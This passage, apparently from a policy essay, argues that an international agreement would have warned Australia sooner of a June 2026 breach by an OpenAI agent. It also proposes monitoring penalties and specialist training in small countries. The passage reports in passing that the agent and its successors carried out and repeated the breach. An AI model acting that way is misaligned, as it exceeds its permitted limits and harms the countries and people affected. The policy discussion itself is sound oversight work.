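If such an agreement had existed in June 2026 and monitoring had alerted OpenAI within two days, the company would have told the US government the next day, and the US government would have called Australia's contact point within another day. Australia would have learned of the breach on about 23 June, before the agent's successors had most of the summer to repeat it. Even if monitoring had failed and OpenAI had found the breach only in August, the warning would have gone to an official on duty instead of a public inbox, and the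 Australian government would have learned of it about a month sooner than it did.

A company could still choose not to monitor closely. National law would have to set the penalties for failing to monitor, and they would have to be much larger than California's. Small countries would also need specialists who could understand a warning and act on it. The existing network of safety institutes could help train them.
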